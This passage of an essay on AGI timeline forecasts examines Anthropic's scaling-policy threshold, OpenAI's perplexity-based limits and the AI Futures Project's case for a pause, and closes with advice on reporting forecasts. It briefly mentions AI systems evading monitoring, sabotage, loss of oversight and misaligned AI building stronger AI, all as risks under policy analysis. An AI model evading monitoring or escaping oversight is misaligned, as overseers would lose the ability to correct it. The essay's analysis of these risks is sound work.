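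On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. The first is that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI was helping much. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one, so if the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold.

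The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report's conclusion was about a single model, while the later statement was about where the company's research is heading.

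Basing a capability trigger on expectations reduces its delay. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is over, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't properly check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing omits the names of the future models, the size of the expected speed-up and its timing. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment.

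The forecast in this argument covers the pace of progress and gives no date for AGI. Anthropic could still meet the threshold if AGI arrived five years later than expected. Its planned response depends on other premises. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for threats from staff and AI systems, and fund ambitious security research. These measures are worthwhile if faster research makes theft, sabotage or loss of oversight more likely. Anthropic also declines to promise that it will follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, companies with weaker protections would set the pace. Someone could accept the forecast and still reject that argument.

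OpenAI's leaders suggested limits that depend on what AI can do. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies promise not to cross common limits until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

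The timeline matters here mainly because it determines how long companies have to agree on a limit. Once agreed, the limit would apply whether a model reached it in 2027 or 2047. The case for limits rests on a warning in the OpenAI post, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI with the aims its makers intended, may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. The proposal also assumes that companies would keep their promises and that perplexity tracks the abilities that need limiting.

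In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disputes the choice of perplexity, replying that the score reflects only the first stage of training and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists some of Kaplan's examples. The loss column is the same kind of text-prediction score, and AECI is Anthropic's index of overall ability.

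| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also objects that companies could shift their scores by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including AI's ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but they don't depend on when AGI will arrive or count against limits in general. Kaplan wants to work with other companies on shared measures, and thinks AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

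The AI Futures Project's argument for a pause depends on dates far more than the other two arguments do. After moving their forecasts for SAR to 2027, Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially, ideally with an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterward.

The forecast makes a pause more urgent, but the case for one also depends on other premises. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies aren't on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build still better AI would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself. Someone who expected SAR in 2027 but thought companies would align it and protect it from theft would have much less reason to support a pause.

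Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and would have a 50% chance of being misaligned if it did. The chance of a misaligned SAR in 2027 is then 30%. Halving either figure lowers that to 15%, but a lower chance of arrival in 2027 mostly postpones the danger to later years, while better alignment removes some of it.

The premises about alignment and theft also depend partly on the date. Companies that aren't ready for SAR in 2027 might be ready in 2035, after eight more years of safety and security research. A later forecast therefore weakens the case for an immediate pause, because people have more time to arrange one and are less certain to need it. The second reason carries little weight for anyone who expects little progress on alignment in those eight years.

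*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 as having "limited operational consequence". That seems right for a government building expertise over many years, but it is wrong for a pause, because an agreement reached in 2028 would be too late for a SAR that arrived in 2027.

### Borrowed opinions and convenient dates

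Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced their November forecasts more than anything else. A reader who moves their AGI forecast earlier because of METR's report, and then again because the AI Futures Project did, has counted much of the same evidence twice. In the earlier example with a 10% false-alarm rate, METR's report raised the probability of self-accelerating progress from 20% to 43%. Applying the same likelihood ratio again would raise it to 69%. The AI Futures Project's own analysis adds some evidence to METR's report, but less than a second independent assessment would.

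Deference can make the evidence look even stronger than it is. Suppose a colleague finds evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, and two others adopt the colleague's view out of trust. If you started at 20%, the evidence should take you to 50%. Treating all three opinions as independent would take you to 94%. It helps to ask forecasters what they believed before they heard anyone else's view. Kokotajlo published both his own reading of the Anthropic surveys and the slower figure he used instead, so readers can see how much of his estimate came from others.

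A wide forecast also makes it easy to pick a convenient date. The wide forecast's 80% interval runs from 1.7 to 37 years, so someone who wants to start the five-year project can assume AGI is 20 years away and value the project at 100, while someone who wants to avoid it can assume three years and value it at zero. Both dates are credible, but the project's value under the whole forecast is 65. You can guard against this by settling the probabilities before working out which project has the higher value, and by asking someone who prefers the other project to check them.

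### A year, a few percentiles or the whole curve

How a forecaster reports a distribution affects which of these mistakes readers can make. The table below summarises the narrow and wide forecasts in three ways, counting from December 2026.

| Format | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2034 | 2034 |
| 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 2031, 2034, 2042 | 2028, 2034, 2064 |
| Read from the full curve: chance within 2 years | 0.3% | 12% |

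A single year is easy to remember, and a series of medians can show roughly which way a forecast is moving. But reporting only a single year makes these two forecasts look identical, although they favour different projects. In the Forethought essay, Ord also warns that when a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss the forecaster and the wider community they belong to. He expects some of this when 2027 comes, because so many news outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a precise prediction.

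Reporting two or three percentiles works best for most readers. Adamczewski suggests wordings of different lengths for the 2023 researcher survey. The fullest adds the range of the experts' answers to his 20% and 80% dates. A shorter one calls automation by 2048 "unlikely (20%)" and says "it probably will (80%)" be feasible by 2103. Keeping the numbers next to the words matters because people disagree about what "unlikely" means.

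For readers who need something even simpler, Adamczewski would accept that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This is better than a median alone, but it omits the 20% chance of an earlier date, which is often what planners most need to know. If there is room for only one more number, it should be that chance.

Percentiles can still hide the shape of a forecast. Someone torn between a fast and a slow hypothesis may think 2030 and 2050 are both much more likely than 2040, and three percentiles won't show the dip between them. The full curve shows the dip and lets readers look up the probability for their own deadline. But many people find such curves hard to read, and a smooth line can make guesses about 2080 look like measurements. A good compromise is to give the percentiles in the text, show the curve beside it, and include the probability of arrival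 by the same fixed year in every update.

Forecasters should also state the conditions their forecasts assume, because a published forecast can affect what happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that early dates can attract money and talent to AI, and can also prompt governments to regulate it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, became a target that chipmakers used to plan their research. If a forecast of early AGI persuades governments to slow development, and AGI then arrives later than predicted, readers need to know whether the forecast had accounted for such a slowdown.

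An invented forecaster who changed their dates after METR's November estimate could report the change like this:

> This December 2026 forecast is for Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and it uses the same definition, condition and method as the August 2026 forecast. The 10% date moved from December 2027 to September 2027 and the 50% date from June 2031 to December 2029, while the 90% date stayed at December 2045. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 rose from 23% to 35%. The forecast changed because METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Other forecasters moved their dates earlier because of the same estimate, so their changes don't count as extra evidence here. The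 90% date didn't change because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and AI may still take a long time to learn the rest of an engineer's job.
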